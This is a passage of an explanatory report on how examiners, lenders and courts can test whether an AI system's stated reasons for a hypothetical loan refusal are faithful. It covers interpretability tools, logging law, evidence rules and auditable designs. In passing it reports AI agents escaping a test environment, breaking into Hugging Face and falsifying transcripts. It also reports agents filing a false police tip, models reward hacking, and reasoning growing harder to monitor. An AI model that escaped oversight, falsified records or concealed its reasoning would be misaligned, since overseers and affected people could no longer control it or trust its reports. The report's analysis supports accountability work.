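The reading is a set of words associated with the activation. No language model writes it, so it can't contain a plausible invented sentence, but it can contain spurious words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some token positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their version sorts the activations into clusters, computes a table for each cluster, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings.

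They judged the lenses by how reliably they revealed the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. On the Dallas question, for example, a good lens should produce "Texas" at a middle layer. The new version did better than the original across their tests, although they present the work as preliminary. For the loan refusal, a lens might return "clerk", "refuse" and "ratio". That list would show that all three concepts were active, but not how they were connected.

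### Testing the description itself

An autoencoder's description is also text written by a language model, so it needs the same scrutiny as the reason field. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that some descriptions contain falsehoods. For example, the description for a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. They found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

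Suppose the description just before the word "refused" reads "clerk recommends refusal, looking for a policy ground to cite". This would be a striking find, but the examiner should run some checks before relying on it:

- **Neighbouring tokens.** Read the descriptions at the tokens just before and after. A claim that appears only once may be invented.
- **Files without a note.** If the descriptions still mention a clerk, the verbalizer is adding what it expects to find in a loan file.
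- **Files where the note makes no difference.** Reruns can identify these. If the descriptions mention the clerk just as often there, they report that the note was present and not that it had an influence.
- **An edited description.** Remove the clerk's advice from the description, rebuild both versions, and add the difference to the model's activation, as with the rabbit. The refusal rate should fall, and a similar-sized edit to an irrelevant detail should leave it roughly unchanged.

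The last check gives the most direct evidence about causes. A failure would be less informative, because the method often fails even when the description seems right.

### What current methods can support

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer gives priority to fully explaining how models work. It says its focus is safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December). A full explanation has proved difficult to achieve. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that do this. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

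Lindsey also says the work has become more urgent because a model's text is becoming a poorer guide to what drove its decisions, which investigations of misbehaviour often need to establish. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

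Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change of direction in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is less cautious about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in even the largest models. He blames much of the earlier confusion on flaws in one old image model and on weak tools. If he is right, examiners may eventually be able to work on the model directly, without a substitute. But even if they knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to trace how thousands of neurons combined to produce one refusal.

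These tools are easier to use for monitoring than for judging a single decision. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies cheating on tasks, and probes that detect it as it happens. Some false alarms are acceptable in monitoring because a person can investigate each one. An examiner's finding about one applicant gets no such check unless the examiner adds one, for example by comparing the internal evidence with the results of reruns.

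### What the lender must have kept

An examiner doesn't need stored activations, because running the same weights on the same text will produce them again. Storing them would also take a lot of space. In a hypothetical model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte numbers per layer, the activations for one token take up 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes. A loan file and reply totaling 3,000 tokens would need about 3.9 gigabytes.

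To recompute them, the examiner feeds the recorded text back through the model, including the model's own reply. The model doesn't have to choose any words again, so the random seed and temperature don't matter. Small rounding differences remain, but they can't send the text in a new direction. Several things do have to survive:

| What to keep | Why the examiner needs it |
|---|---|
| Weights of the exact version, with a hash | A later version computes different activations |
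| The complete input, including any instructions the provider added | A missing passage can alter every activation after it |
| Every token the model generated, including the raw chain of thought | The activations behind "refused" depend on all the text before it |
| Serving software and number format | They keep rounding differences small |
| Probes, autoencoders or substitute models for that version | Researchers train these for a particular model, and making new ones takes time |

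The raw chain of thought is the item a lender is most likely to lack. If the model wrote 600 words before deciding and the record has only a summary of them, the examiner cannot recover the activations that led to the decision.

Recomputed activations show what these weights do with this text, but they do not prove that this computation ran on the day of the refusal. Belay's authenticated states were meant to provide that proof. With recomputed activations alone, the examiner still depends on the record for the model version, or on an attestation.

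### Who can look

Anyone with suitable hardware and the necessary skill can examine an open-weight model. Boppana and colleagues, at Goodfire and Harvard, examined a 671-billion-parameter model that neither institution had made. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and trained autoencoders for several open models, so an examiner may not have to train one from scratch.

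The provider of a closed model controls the weights, and outsiders can see only what it allows. The blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an investigation that ran into this limit. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it may have missed better forgeries.

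The investigators could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. So even on the developer's premises, outside experts had to rely largely on the agents' own text, some of which the agents had altered.

A lender that used a closed model would have to ask the provider to examine the refusal. The provider may still have the weights after it withdraws a model from sale, and if the lender stored the encrypted reasoning, the provider might be able to decrypt it and recover the missing text. But the provider would be investigating its own product, and the applicant could not repeat the work. An independent examiner with supervised access to the weights could address the first problem, if the provider had kept the weights and agreed to give access.

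## What laws and courts require of the record

Different laws require different properties of a decision record, so a lender can fully meet one duty and breach another with the same entry. US rules would apply directly to the hypothetical refusal, and EU rules would apply if the lender made the same kind of decision about someone in the EU.

| Property | Source of the duty | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
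| Traceability | EU AI Act, Article 12 | "automatic recording of events (logs)" |
| Retention of logs | EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | "at least six months" |
| Retention of the material used | US Regulation B | "any other written or recorded information used in evaluating the application" |
| Faithfulness of the reasons | Official commentary on Regulation B | "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" |
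| Explanation of the decision | EU AI Act, Article 86 | "clear and meaningful explanations" |
| Explanation of the logic | EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| Integrity of a copy | US Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) | "a process of digital identification" |

### Logging and retention under the AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

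The official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring of it after sale, and to monitoring of its operation by the organisation that uses it. The text sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, so a lender has to work out for itself which events are relevant.

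The original loan record contains the inputs, model version, steps and outcome, and would probably satisfy Article 12. The record in the variation where the harness discarded an approval and asked again is less likely to. The discarded approval seems plainly relevant to monitoring how the system operates, so leaving it out might breach the article even if every hash verified. The lender could dispute this because, as Zhao points out, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

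The lender's record may also say too little about the clerk's role. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient when people and AI work on a decision together, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. The lender's record includes the clerk's note, but does not show whether the lender had asked the clerk for advice or only for facts, or whether it expected the model to follow the advice. The paper is interpreting Article 12, whose wording does not require these details.

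Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months (DATUREX, *Art. 19 AI Act*), and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems (European Commission, *Article 26*). A lender that builds its own loan system around another company's model could be both a provider and a deployer. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, which would normally exclude a chain of thought that the model's developer withholds. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that EU financial law requires, so other rules may extend the period.

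Six months is short for a dispute. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to keep a consumer's application and the other recorded information used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the consumer of the decision. That would include the clerk's note. If an employee deleted the note after a complaint, the lender would be in breach, whether or not a seal on the log exposed the deletion.

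### Whether the law requires a seal

Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require hashes, signatures or any other means of detecting tampering. A lender that stored its logs in an ordinary editable file could comply with their wording.

A requirement for tamper evidence does appear in technical drafts, which readers can easily mistake for law. Zhao quotes a draft from an IETF working group: "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". The "MUST" applies to software that implements the draft, and Zhao notes that it creates no legal duty.

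Other laws might support a seal indirectly. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, and the GDPR requires appropriate security for personal data. A regulator could treat an unprotected log as a security failure under either law. But neither requires a particular method, and a lender could comply with ordinary access controls that block outsiders but still let its own staff rewrite the log.

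Article 12 also does not require the log to contain reasons. The Singapore Consensus, which is voluntary international guidance, recommends logging traces of reasoning, but a lender that uses a closed model could follow that recommendation only in part, by storing whatever summary the developer provides.

### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the new dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*:

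- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, including access to essential services, the category that covers credit
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates

The lender therefore has about a year before Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply to it. It may have longer, because Article 111(2) generally exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly.

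The amending regulation cites the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal. Conformity with an international standard does not by itself create this presumption. Two standards that cover logging were still drafts at the end of 2025: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that also covers transparency and human oversight. A supplier that advertises conformity with either should state the edition.

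### The actual reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B comes closest to requiring faithfulness. A lender that refuses credit must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them, and the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". The official commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender uses a credit-scoring system, it must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant might not see how that factor relates to creditworthiness. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

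In the invented rerun counts, removing the clerk's note cut refusals by 68 percentage points, while bringing the 46% ratio within the limit cut them by only about 6. If the lender copied the sentence about the ratio into its refusal notice, the notice would include a minor factor and omit the main one. That would probably breach Regulation B, even though the sentence is specific enough to pass a quick check. The seal would then help the applicant by preserving the inaccurate reason in the lender's own log.

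If either factor alone would have led to refusal, both were arguably principal reasons. A notice that gave only the ratio would be incomplete, even though the ratio was enough for a refusal.

The contents of an accurate notice are less obvious. "Our clerk advised refusal" resembles saying that the decision was based on the lender's internal standards or policies, which is insufficient under Regulation B. The lender would need to find out why the clerk advised refusal. If the clerk noted irregular income, the lender can give that as the reason. If the clerk wrote only "refuse", the lender may be unable to write an adequate notice from its records. If the clerk objected to the applicant's religion or national origin, the lender has a discrimination problem that a notice cannot fix.

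A notice can satisfy Regulation B's rule on reasons even if the decision was unsound. If the harness had misread the applicant's debts, a notice citing the 46% ratio could still faithfully state the reason for the decision, even though the figure was false. Regulation B excuses some mechanical, electronic and clerical errors in notices if the lender shows that they were unintentional and happened despite reasonable procedures to avoid them. A misread figure might qualify. An unfaithful reason would be harder to excuse if the lender had never tested whether its model's reasons were accurate.

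The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator responsible for Regulation B, said in circulars on AI in 2022 and 2023 that lenders must give accurate reasons however complex their algorithms are, and that they can't simply choose the nearest reason on a sample form. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and has changed its priorities since, so anyone citing these circulars should first check their status. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the regulation and its commentary, so it applies whether or not the circulars are still in effect.

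### Explanations under EU law

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where the person considers the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse, and where no other EU law provides it. Article 86 does not expressly require the explanation to match the model's internal process, but an explanation that left out the decisive element would be unlikely to cover the "main elements". Because the right depends on the high-risk classification, lenders will probably not have to provide these explanations in practice before December 2027.

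Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR already entitles people to information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she could ask for an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, and neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough.

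The court suggested it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. An examiner can test such a statement directly, unlike a general account of the model's logic. Suppose the lender told the applicant, "We would have approved the loan if your ratio had been 40%." In the invented counts, the model still refused 84% of the time at that ratio, so the statement would be false for most runs.

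Under the same judgment, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. An examiner might then be able to see material that the lender refuses to show the applicant, if the lender has it.

Article 15(1)(h) mainly concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The lender might argue that the right doesn't apply because a clerk took part. It would then have to show that the clerk really influenced the outcome, which would contradict the reason in its record.

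### Authentication and hearsay

A party that wants to use the record in a US federal court must first authenticate it. Rule 901(a), which Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) quotes, requires enough evidence to support a finding that the item "is what the proponent claims it is". How much a seal helps therefore depends on the claim. Hashes and anchors are good evidence that the item is the log as it stood on 3 March, but they are no evidence that it shows why the model refused.

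Since 2017, two rules have allowed a written certificate to replace a live witness in proving authenticity. Rule 902(14) covers copied data. A qualified person hashes the original and the copy, confirms that the values match, and certifies the result. This shows that the copy is exact, but not what happened to the original before it was copied. If an employee had deleted the clerk's note and rebuilt the chain before the copy was made, the hashes would still match and the certificate would be correct.

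Rule 902(13) covers records from an electronic process or system "that produces an accurate result". A technician could certify that the harness records times and messages correctly. It would be much harder to certify that the model accurately reports the causes of its decisions, and the technician would need evidence from tests. The official note to the rule gives a comparable example from a defamation case, where a certificate may establish that a printout is an authentic copy of a web page, but the defendant can still object that they never put the defamatory statement there. Opponents can also still raise any other objection, including hearsay.

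Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Under the federal rules, only a person can make a statement. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writes that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The model's sentence about the ratio may therefore avoid a hearsay objection that would apply to the same sentence from a loan officer.

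The clerk is a person, so the note can be hearsay. An exception for business records may admit it if someone with knowledge made it at about the time of the events, as a regular practice of the business. The opponent can defeat the exception by showing that the note's source or how it was prepared makes it untrustworthy. If the applicant offers the note against the lender, the exception isn't needed, because under the rules an employee's statement about matters within their job counts as the employer's own.

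| Item | What a party wants to prove with it | Main question for the court | Does a seal help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome field | The lender's system refused the application | Authenticity | Yes |
| Clerk's note | The model received advice to refuse | Authenticity | Yes |
| Clerk's note, offered by the lender | The applicant was a bad risk | Hearsay | Only with authenticity |
| "Debt-to-income ratio of 46% exceeds the 43% limit" | The ratio caused the refusal | Reliability | No |

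### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 requires expert opinions to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. It covers AI output that an expert relies on when testifying. Furman identifies a gap when a party offers the output without an expert, for example with a certificate under Rule 902(13) or through a witness who merely "pressed the button".

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same standards as expert testimony to AI output that would count as expert opinion if a witness gave it. The first draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence, which most commentators considered too broad. Some also feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this".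 Commentators also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association were among those who told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The redraft of May 2026 covers only "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. If such a rule applied to the lender's sentence about the ratio, an expert who had only read the log could say little about reliability. Rerunning the decision with and without the note would give the expert findings to report, but in this case they would hurt the lender.

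Proposed Rule 707 is a long way from taking effect. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided on 7 May 2026 not to recommend it for now, and that the Standing Committee above it sent the rule back for further study in June. In mid-May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether it needs Rule 707 or a companion draft, Rule 901(c), according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027. Until a new rule exists, an applicant who doubts the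 model's stated reason has to challenge it under the general rules on authenticity, relevance and expert evidence.

### Accountability when nobody can read the reasoning

In *Suspicious Minds*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI systems whose reasoning people cannot monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not sacrifice scrutiny for greater capability. They begin with the incidents of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department.

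The legal consequences of an act often depend on the reason for it. A false tip may be a mistake or a deliberate deception. A lender can lawfully refuse an applicant because of their debt ratio, but not because of their religion. If a model's reasoning is unreadable and its stated reasons are unreliable, a court loses one source of evidence about why the model acted as it did.

A strong reply is that accountability does not depend on reading anyone's thoughts. People also give inaccurate accounts of their reasons, and courts infer their motives from their conduct. Employers answer for wrongs their staff commit at work, and manufacturers can be liable for defective products even if they meant no harm. Legislators could likewise make companies responsible for what their deployed AI systems do. Requiring readable reasoning by law might even backfire, since developers could comply with text that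 reads well but has little to do with the decision.

The reply is convincing where the complaint is about harm. Hugging Face can show how the break-in harmed it without knowing why the agents broke in. The reply is less convincing where the law makes the reason the issue, as Regulation B does. Reruns can partly establish the reason for the loan decision, but they are much less useful for an agent that acted once, over several days, on systems that have since changed. Readable reasoning would be most valuable in those cases, and O'Keefe and Winter's argument is strongest there.

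Both approaches depend on someone having preserved the evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that US state laws on AI safety require developers to report incidents but do not specify what evidence they must preserve. A developer could therefore report an incident on time and then delete the only copy of the agent's reasoning.

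## Building records whose reasons can be tested

The hypothetical lender's record couldn't show whether the debt-to-income ratio or the clerk's note led to the refusal. The lender could design its system so that an examiner can tell which one did. Its options range from labelling the reasons properly to replacing the part of the system that makes the decision.

### Labelling the reasons

The record has one "reason" field, and nothing in it shows where the sentence came from. The lender could store three more facts with each piece of stated reasoning:

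- its kind: raw chain of thought, provider's summary, post-hoc rationale or output of an explanation method
- the model or program that wrote it
- whether it came before or after the outcome in the model's original reply

These labels take up almost no space, and they stop a reader from mistaking a justification for a cause. The harness writes them, so they can be wrong, though a second writer's copy of the reply would expose a false order. Text correctly labeled "written before the outcome" can still be unfaithful.

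The lender should also keep the raw chain of thought if it can get it, because several of the tests require it. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, since the text may repeat the applicant's personal details and whatever the clerk wrote about them.

### Keeping what later tests need

To rerun a decision, the lender needs the complete input and continued access to the exact model version. Privacy rules may limit how much of the input it can keep, and it matters when identifying details are removed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes an agent that receives a document with codes in place of identifying details. If the lender replaced applicants' names this way before the model read the file, the stored input would match what the model read, and a rerun would still be valid. If the lender removed the names only when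 it wrote the log, the rerun would use a different file from the original.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with a seal. Tallam's design never edits a sealed record, so corrections go into new records that refer to the old ones. A lender that deletes old entries must either keep the hashes that link the rest of the log or accept that nobody can verify entries from before a certain date. One solution is to store the application file outside the log and seal only its hash, so that the lender can delete the file when the retention period ends without breaking the chain. The lender should add a random value before hashing, because otherwise anyone could recover a short entry such as "$2,300" by hashing every plausible amount. Once the file is deleted, though, nobody can rerun the decision.

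Trade secrets limit access to the model. A lender that uses a closed model could negotiate a contract requiring the provider to keep the model version and its raw reasoning for a fixed period and to let an independent examiner use them under supervision. If the provider refuses, the lender can choose an open-weight model, which may be less capable, or accept that some disputes cannot be resolved.

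### Computing the decision from the reasons

Better storage makes the reasons easier to test but no more likely to be true. If software calculates the outcome from the stated reasons, that part of the record necessarily shows how the system reached the outcome. This design restricts what the system can do, so it is most worthwhile where a wrong or unexplained decision does serious harm.

#### Scorecards

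The simplest version is a scoring model that a person can work through by hand. This invented scorecard needs 65 points for approval:

| Factor | Applicant | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 46% | 10 | 40 |
| Missed payments in two years | None | 30 | 30 |
| Time in current job | 14 months | 12 | 20 |
| Total | | 52 | 90 |

The applicant lost 30 points on the ratio and 8 on time in the job. Full marks for time in the job would have raised the total only to 60, while full marks for the ratio would have raised it to 82. The ratio was therefore decisive, and an examiner can confirm this without running a language model. The clerk's note earns no points and cannot affect the outcome unless the clerk also typed in the figures.

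The scorecard doesn't show why a ratio of 46% earns 10 points. Somebody chose that point value or fitted it to past loans, which may reflect old prejudices. A scorecard also can't account for a letter explaining an unusual income, and it may predict repayment less accurately than a more complex model.

#### Rules applied to extracted facts

Many systems now use a language model only to read documents and leave the decision to ordinary software. In the pricing system of *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (2026), the model extracts facts from informal travel orders and picks among set options, a separate engine does all the arithmetic, and staff can override the result at three stages. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives the model a larger role in its own system for deciding eligibility. The model reads official sources and writes the rules as code, which a logic engine then applies.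 The engine agreed with every formal test case in the paper's own benchmark. The paper acknowledges that this agreement follows from running a fixed specification and does not remove the uncertainty about whether the model wrote the right rules. It relies on tests approved by subject experts to check the rules.

Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, tested such a design on invented medical bills. Software first checks each bill against the fee catalogue, for instance for services that a doctor can't bill together. A language model then judges whether the medical notes support each item, contradict it or lack required information. The model must quote the notes word for word when it judges that they support or contradict an item. If the quotation is missing or doesn't appear in the notes, the software marks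 the finding as incomplete. Finally, the software applies a fixed order of priority to both sets of findings to decide the outcome, and approves a bill only if every item has support.

The researchers compared this with asking the same model to judge the whole bill at once. There were 36 bills, and a false approval is one that should have had another outcome:

| Model | Correct, separate checks | Correct, model alone | False approvals, separate checks | False approvals, model alone |
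|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31B | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma, 27B | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

The separate checks prevented outcomes that contradicted the reasons given for them, though they did not consistently make decisions more accurate. When the larger Qwen3 model judged one bill on its own, it recorded that no rule applied to an item but approved the bill anyway. Given the same gap, the software returned a result that the bill could not be evaluated.

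The quotation rule rejected 21 of the models' findings, 19 of which were right. In one case the notes stated that no examination had taken place, and Gemma correctly reported a contradiction but quoted nothing, so the software could not reject the charge. Passing the rule is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the rule checks only that the quoted words exist. As Hölter and colleagues point out, a single matching letter would pass. The trial was small, with one run per model, and another language model had helped to write the cases.

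#### Programs that produce the answer

Some methods have the model write the problem itself in a formal language. *Logic-LM* (2023) works in three stages: a language model translates the question into symbols, a logic solver computes the answer, and a language model or a set of rules puts that answer back into words. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes a similar method, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which translates the question into a language such as Python. For the loan, the model might write:

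`refuse = (2300 / 5000) > 0.43`

A computer evaluates this line, so the comparison produces the refusal. *Logic-LM* calls such reasoning faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct", but a line with 0.34 instead of 0.43 would still be a faithful record of a bad decision. The line doesn't show why the model wrote those numbers.

*VeryTrace* (2026) formalises reasoning that a model has already written, so that software can check the steps. To check the translation, a second language model scores it from 1 to 10 for how well it captures the original text. A high score indicates that the formal version matches the text, but the text itself could still be a rationalisation.

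#### Influence through the extracted facts

The clerk's note can affect even a decision that software computes. Suppose the credit report lists payments of $1,800 a month, plus $500 on a loan that the applicant may already have repaid. Someone has to decide whether the $500 counts:

| Treatment of the $500 | Monthly debts | Ratio | Outcome under the 43% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | $2,300 | 46% | Refused |
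| Does not count | $1,800 | 36% | Approved |

If the language model reads "advise refusal" before making this choice, the note could decide the outcome even though every recorded calculation would be correct. The quotation rule wouldn't help, because the $500 appears in the report.

The lender can prevent this by giving the extracting model only the credit report. Hölter and colleagues similarly send their model only what it needs to judge one item. Withholding the note is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it, because a note the model never receives can't influence it. Other passages in the report could still sway the extraction, so the lender should rerun that step with those passages removed. Extraction is easier to check than the whole decision because an examiner can compare a debt figure with bank statements.

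### Training a model to disclose its influences

When a decision depends on judgement that no rule captures, the lender may still want a language model to make it. Developers can then try to train the model to give more faithful reasons. Counterfactual Simulation Training, which Hase and Potts introduced in February 2026, does this with pairs of related questions:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as the user's own opinion, and run the model with and without it.
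2. Show a second model, the simulator, the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue. Ask it to predict the answer without the cue.
3. Count the reasoning as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If it is wrong, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the reasoning so that it admits the cue's influence. Try up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model towards the faithful texts and away from the unfaithful ones, then repeat for up to six rounds.

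In the loan example, if the reasoning cites only the ratio, the simulator would predict that the model also refuses the loan without the note. If the model actually approves the loan without the note, the reasoning fails the test. Reasoning that attributes the refusal to the note also fails if the model would have refused anyway, so a model can't pass by always citing the note.

Hase and Potts trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. They scored how well the simulator detected a cue's influence with:

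score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A simulator scores zero if it never suspects a cue or if it always suspects one. Across four sets of questions on logic, ethics and law, training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 percentage points. On the logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The best prompt raised the largest Qwen3 model's score by only about 11 points, compared with about 36 for training. The training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points.

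A lender would want to know whether these gains extend to influences that were not part of the training. The results vary:

| Influence | Result |
|---|---|
| Six new cues of a similar kind | Score of 81% for gpt-oss-120b |
| Trained cues on new sets of questions | Gains of 28 to 47 points for the smaller gpt-oss-20b |
| Cues against an answer, even after training on them | 53% before, 57% after |
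| General changes to the question, after training on such changes | Simulator about 2 points more accurate |
| Moving between cues and general changes | No transfer |

Training worked on cues that argue for an answer but hardly helped on cues that argue against one. Hase and Potts suspect that models handle negation badly. A lender would therefore have to test both "Refuse this applicant," which resembles the first kind of cue, and "Do not approve this applicant," which gives the same advice but resembles the second.

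In another test, the cue appeared only in the version that the simulator had to predict. The trained model then had to guess which influence to discuss, and often chose the wrong one. The method is therefore more promising for a note already in the file than for an influence that the model has no reason to mention.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* leaves the reward unchanged. Its most successful method changes how training adjusts the weights, so that only the tokens of the chain of thought contribute directly to the adjustment. The researchers used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems without hints, then tested the model with wrong hints. It followed them about as often as a model with ordinary training did, but when it followed one, its reasoning reflected the hint, at least implicitly, about 90% of the time. Ordinary training made such signs rarer over time.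 This is encouraging evidence of transfer, though from one small model and one kind of hint.

Both methods mainly reveal an influence without removing it. A lender that wants clerks' notes to have no effect could train the model to make the same decision with and without them. Pres and colleagues propose a consistency objective of this kind, but warn that consistency training has also made models more inclined to agree with users in some experiments. All these methods need access to training, which few customers of closed models have. A model trained on a set of hints will also do well on those hints whether or not it has become more open in general, so the lender should keep some tests out of training.

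### Testing on a schedule

A complaint may arrive after the provider has withdrawn the model, so the lender should run counterfactual tests while the model is in use. It could test before launch, after every change to the model or instructions, and once a month in between. For example, it could take 100 recent files that contain clerks' notes and run each 20 times with the note and 20 times without:

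100 files × 2 versions × 20 runs = 4,000 model calls

This gives a useful average but a rough result for each applicant. With 20 runs per version, the 95% margin of error for one file can reach 31 percentage points either way. The lender could rerun the files with the largest gaps more times.

The lender should seal the test results alongside the decision records, with the model version, the prompts, the scoring criterion and every count. It should also give the test plan to an outside party before testing starts. Otherwise it could run ten tests and seal only the most favourable one, and the log would still be valid.

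Even if the lender is honest, a good result is limited evidence of faithfulness. *SIFT* (2026), a study of faithfulness detectors, notes that nobody can observe faithfulness directly. Researchers approximate it by planting a decisive cue or by asking experts to audit the reasoning. A detector also produces a score, and the reasoning counts as faithful only if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 can improve the lender's reported rate without any change in the model, so the threshold belongs in the sealed plan.

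### Sealing an explanation with the decision

Some designs seal an explanation with each decision. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes a signed "decision-evidence packet" for conventional scoring models. The packet covers the applicant's data, the prediction, the contribution of each causal path, and how the decision would have differed if a protected attribute, such as sex, had been different.

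The packet also contains the hash of a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The institution publishes a commitment to this graph in advance and marks each path from the protected attribute to the decision as allowed or forbidden. This stops a lender from waiting for a complaint and then picking whichever explanation method makes it look best. An auditor can calculate:

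causal harm rate = share of applicants whose decision changes when the attribute changes along forbidden paths only

Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the measure on synthetic loan applicants. They built direct discrimination by gender into one version of the data, and the harm rate was 0.430. They then removed the graph's arrow from gender to the decision but left the discrimination in the data. The rate fell to 0.012, the same as in the version with no discrimination.

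A lender with that incomplete graph could sign a reassuring packet for every applicant, and each signature would verify. The same would happen if the invented lender's graph had no arrow from the clerk's note to the outcome. Kareem and Çeliktaş assume an honest issuer and recommend expert checks of the graph. Publishing the graph is still useful, because an auditor can dispute a missing arrow and test whether it belongs there by removing the note.

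Tallam's Five-Plane architecture seals a different kind of explanation. An AI agent proposes an action, and separate software decides whether to allow, change, delay or stop it. The sealed record includes the ruling, the policy clauses behind it, whether other systems carried it out, and the chain of people and agents who delegated the authority. Tallam calls this "the full account of the decision, not a summary".

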